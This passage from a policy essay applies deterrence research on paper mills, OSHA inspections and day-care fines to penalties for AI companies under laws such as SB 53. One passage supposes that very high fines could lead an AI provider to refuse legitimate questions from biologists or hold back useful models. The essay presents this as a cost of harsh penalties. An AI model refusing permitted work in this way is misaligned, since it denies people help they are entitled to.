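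Fining one more mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the fined mill. The overall reduction fell to about 27% in the second year. Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

The fines average about $2,700 across all violations, so the mills can hardly have been responding to the average cost of a violation. Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a mill doesn't know how strict its regulator is and learns from what happens to its neighbours. A fine on any mill in the state makes the threat of a fine believable, but that fades if no more fines follow.

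The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%. If that ratio held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%. Becker had noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity, although he found no prominent theory that explained why.

Regulators did not impose these fines at random, and a state that fines a mill may be getting tougher in other ways too. Shimshack and Ward allowed for inspections, local conditions and lasting differences between mills, but could not rule this out completely. The mills also reported their own discharges. The researchers found no sign that reported compliance after a fine differed when an inspector was present. However, inspectors had to discuss each visit with the mill's managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its discharges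 for the visit, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during laboratory tests, and this check would have missed it.

### Inspections and press releases

The evidence on inspections is better, because California's workplace-safety regulator used a lottery to choose some of the firms it inspected in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

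The researchers found no significant effect on jobs, sales or survival. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the estimate for sales was consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. The Department of Labor's review of the study rated the evidence of cause and effect only "moderate". The regulator had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The study also does not separate the effect of inspectors pointing out hazards from the effect of fear of a penalty.

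Publicity may deter more than either. In 2009 the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Firms just below the cutoff had usually behaved about as badly as firms just above it, but only those above it got the publicity. The economist Matthew Johnson used this difference in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to measure how the press releases affected other workplaces.

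After OSHA issued a press release, violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same reduction. In his 2017 draft he had estimated 40 or more, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, a former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

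Bad publicity made a difference only where strong unions gave workers bargaining power. *Regulation by shaming* (2020) gives a likely reason, which is that publicity helps workers demand safer conditions and unions help them press the demand.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can also increase the behaviour it penalises. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups almost doubled at those centres and did not noticeably change at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, parents kept arriving late.

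The contract had never specified what would happen to late parents. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had worried about some unknown and possibly serious consequence if they were late too often. They learned from the fine that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, and the old worry did not return when the fine ended.

Researchers have not always found this effect. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues repeated the study as a survey in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020). They found that fines deterred people, who went back to their old behaviour once the fines stopped. They caution that a survey is not a field experiment. Gneezy and Rustichini could easily imagine a very large fine stopping late pick-ups altogether.

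A provider's lawyers could likewise treat a $1 million ceiling as the price of leaving out a test, but only if the company believed nothing worse could follow. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes that hard to believe, because consumer law sets no fixed limit on total penalties and the state is also seeking court orders. A federal law that replaced such lawsuits with a modest fixed penalty might weaken deterrence. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this danger because it would leave general consumer law in place.

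### From paper mills to AI companies

No comparable study of AI providers exists, and there may never be a good one. Levine and colleagues could count injuries at 818 firms, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and nobody can count the catastrophes that a fine prevented. Researchers could at most measure intermediate steps, such as whether companies run the tests they promised and how quickly they report incidents.

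The finding that companies learn from each other's fines probably applies best to AI. The leading AI companies follow one another's legal troubles closely, so if one were penalized, the others' legal departments would hear about it the same day. The lesson would be less precise than it was for the mills, which all had numerical limits on the same pollutants. Each AI company writes its own framework, so Anthropic would learn little about its own duties from a fine for OpenAI's missing risk tiers, but it would learn that California's Attorney General was willing to use SB 53. A first fine, even a small one, might therefore change companies' behavior more than a higher maximum penalty that nobody expects the state to impose.

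Even if small fines deter paper mills, they may not deter AI companies. A mill that exceeds its pollution limit saves some money on production or water treatment, whereas an AI company that releases a model before its rivals may win customers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Company size may also affect the response. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If AI companies respond the same way, inspections will achieve little unless other enforcement action follows.

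The comparison with the mills is weakest on detection. The mills measured their discharges every month and sent the figures to the regulator, so a violation was usually visible even when it went unpunished, but a rigged filter may stay hidden for years. At a $1 million ceiling, raising the chance of a penalty from 10% to 50% increases the expected fine as much as raising the ceiling to $5 million does, and the mills' behaviour suggests that raising the chance would work better. Illinois's audits and rewards for whistleblowers could help raise it.

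The effect of publicity is harder to judge. Few people had heard of the workplaces named in OSHA's press releases, but newspapers already cover OpenAI's disputes, so an official announcement would add less. Skilled AI researchers may have some of the bargaining power that unions gave other workers, because rival companies want to hire them. It is unknown whether they would use it if their employer violated its safety framework.

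### Turnover, executives and court orders

Fines based on turnover keep pace with companies that grow as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. A fixed maximum fine that looked serious then is now about a twelfth as large relative to the company's revenue. Turnover-based fines also tend to rise with the number of people who use a model, and so with the harm a bad one could do.

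Economic theory only partly supports basing fines on turnover. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the fine depends on the harm and the chance of detection, so a rich company should pay the same as a poor one that does the same harm and is equally likely to be caught. Turnover is at best a proxy for the harm or the company's gain, and sometimes a bad one. If a laboratory has a dangerous model but no sales yet, a percentage of its turnover is zero, which is a good reason to combine the percentage with a fixed sum, as the AI Act does.

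Personal liability addresses a different weakness of company fines, which is that shareholders bear the cost while the executive who approved an early release may have earned a bonus for it. A penalty that the executive must pay and the company may not reimburse gives the executive a financial reason to comply. At the paper mills, employees who deliberately misreported discharges risked prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no evidence of widespread misreporting. That is consistent with personal liability deterring misreporting but doesn't prove it, because the study had no comparison group of mills without that threat.

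Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only once fines have reached the most the offender can pay, since a fine transfers money while prison leaves everyone worse off. Penalizing individuals also raises practical problems. Many people work on a model's safeguards, and a company could choose a junior employee to sign the attestation and take the blame. An executive who fears liability may also avoid asking for test results, unless the law has a due-care standard.

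A court order that delays a release could cost a company far more than most fines. If a new model would raise revenue by 10% at a company of Anthropic's size, the company would lose or postpone about $554 million in sales during a 30-day delay. Some customers would wait and pay later, but others would go to a competitor. An order can also prevent the harm instead of punishing it afterwards. But if the model was safe after all, the company has lost sales and the public has gone without a useful product, and the court can't correct the mistake by refunding a fine.

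### The case against very high fines

Courts and regulators sometimes clear guilty companies and penalise innocent ones, and high penalties make these mistakes more costly. Polinsky and Shavell show that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. In the earlier example of a $1 million fine, suppose the state investigates one company in ten, whether or not it has done anything wrong. If the state wrongly clears 20% of the guilty companies it investigates, a violator's expected fine falls from $100,000 to $80,000. If it also wrongly penalises 10% of the innocent companies it investigates, a company that complies can expect to pay $10,000. Complying then saves $70,000 instead of $100,000.

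Raising the fine restores the deterrence but also raises the amount an innocent company can expect to pay. With a $1 billion fine, the compliant company would expect to pay $10 million. It would then have a reason to take precautions that do little for safety but look good to an investigator. An AI provider might refuse legitimate questions from biologists, or hold back a model that could help hospitals find weaknesses in their software. Smaller companies might leave the market. Levine and colleagues found no job losses, which is some evidence against this fear, but they studied safety inspections, not billion-dollar fines. The danger is greatest where the rule is vague, as with "appropriate" safeguards, and much smaller where the violation is reporting a false test score.

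Very high fines for minor breaches can also encourage serious ones. If a company owes the maximum for reporting an incident a day late, it has little more to lose by never reporting it. Polinsky and Shavell call the solution marginal deterrence. The penalty should rise with the harm, so that an offender always has a reason to stop.

High fines also strengthen a provider's existing reasons to promise little and keep quiet about incidents. But fines can improve disclosure if they penalize failure to report. Levine told Congress that after OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. He gave this as an example of better records making workplaces look more dangerous. If a similar fine worked on AI companies, reported incidents would probably rise, and a legislature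 would be wrong to take the increase as a sign that the fine had failed.

Lower fines for companies that report themselves could encourage disclosure and still deter violations. Shimshack and Ward cite work by Kaplow and Shavell showing that regulators can get offenders to report their own violations without making violations much more attractive. Suppose the fine for a hidden incident is $30 million and the chance of discovery is 10%. Hiding the incident costs $3 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will report it if the fine for a reported incident is slightly lower than $3 million. The discount has to be larger when discovery is less likely. At a 1% chance, the fine for a reported incident would have to be below $300,000.
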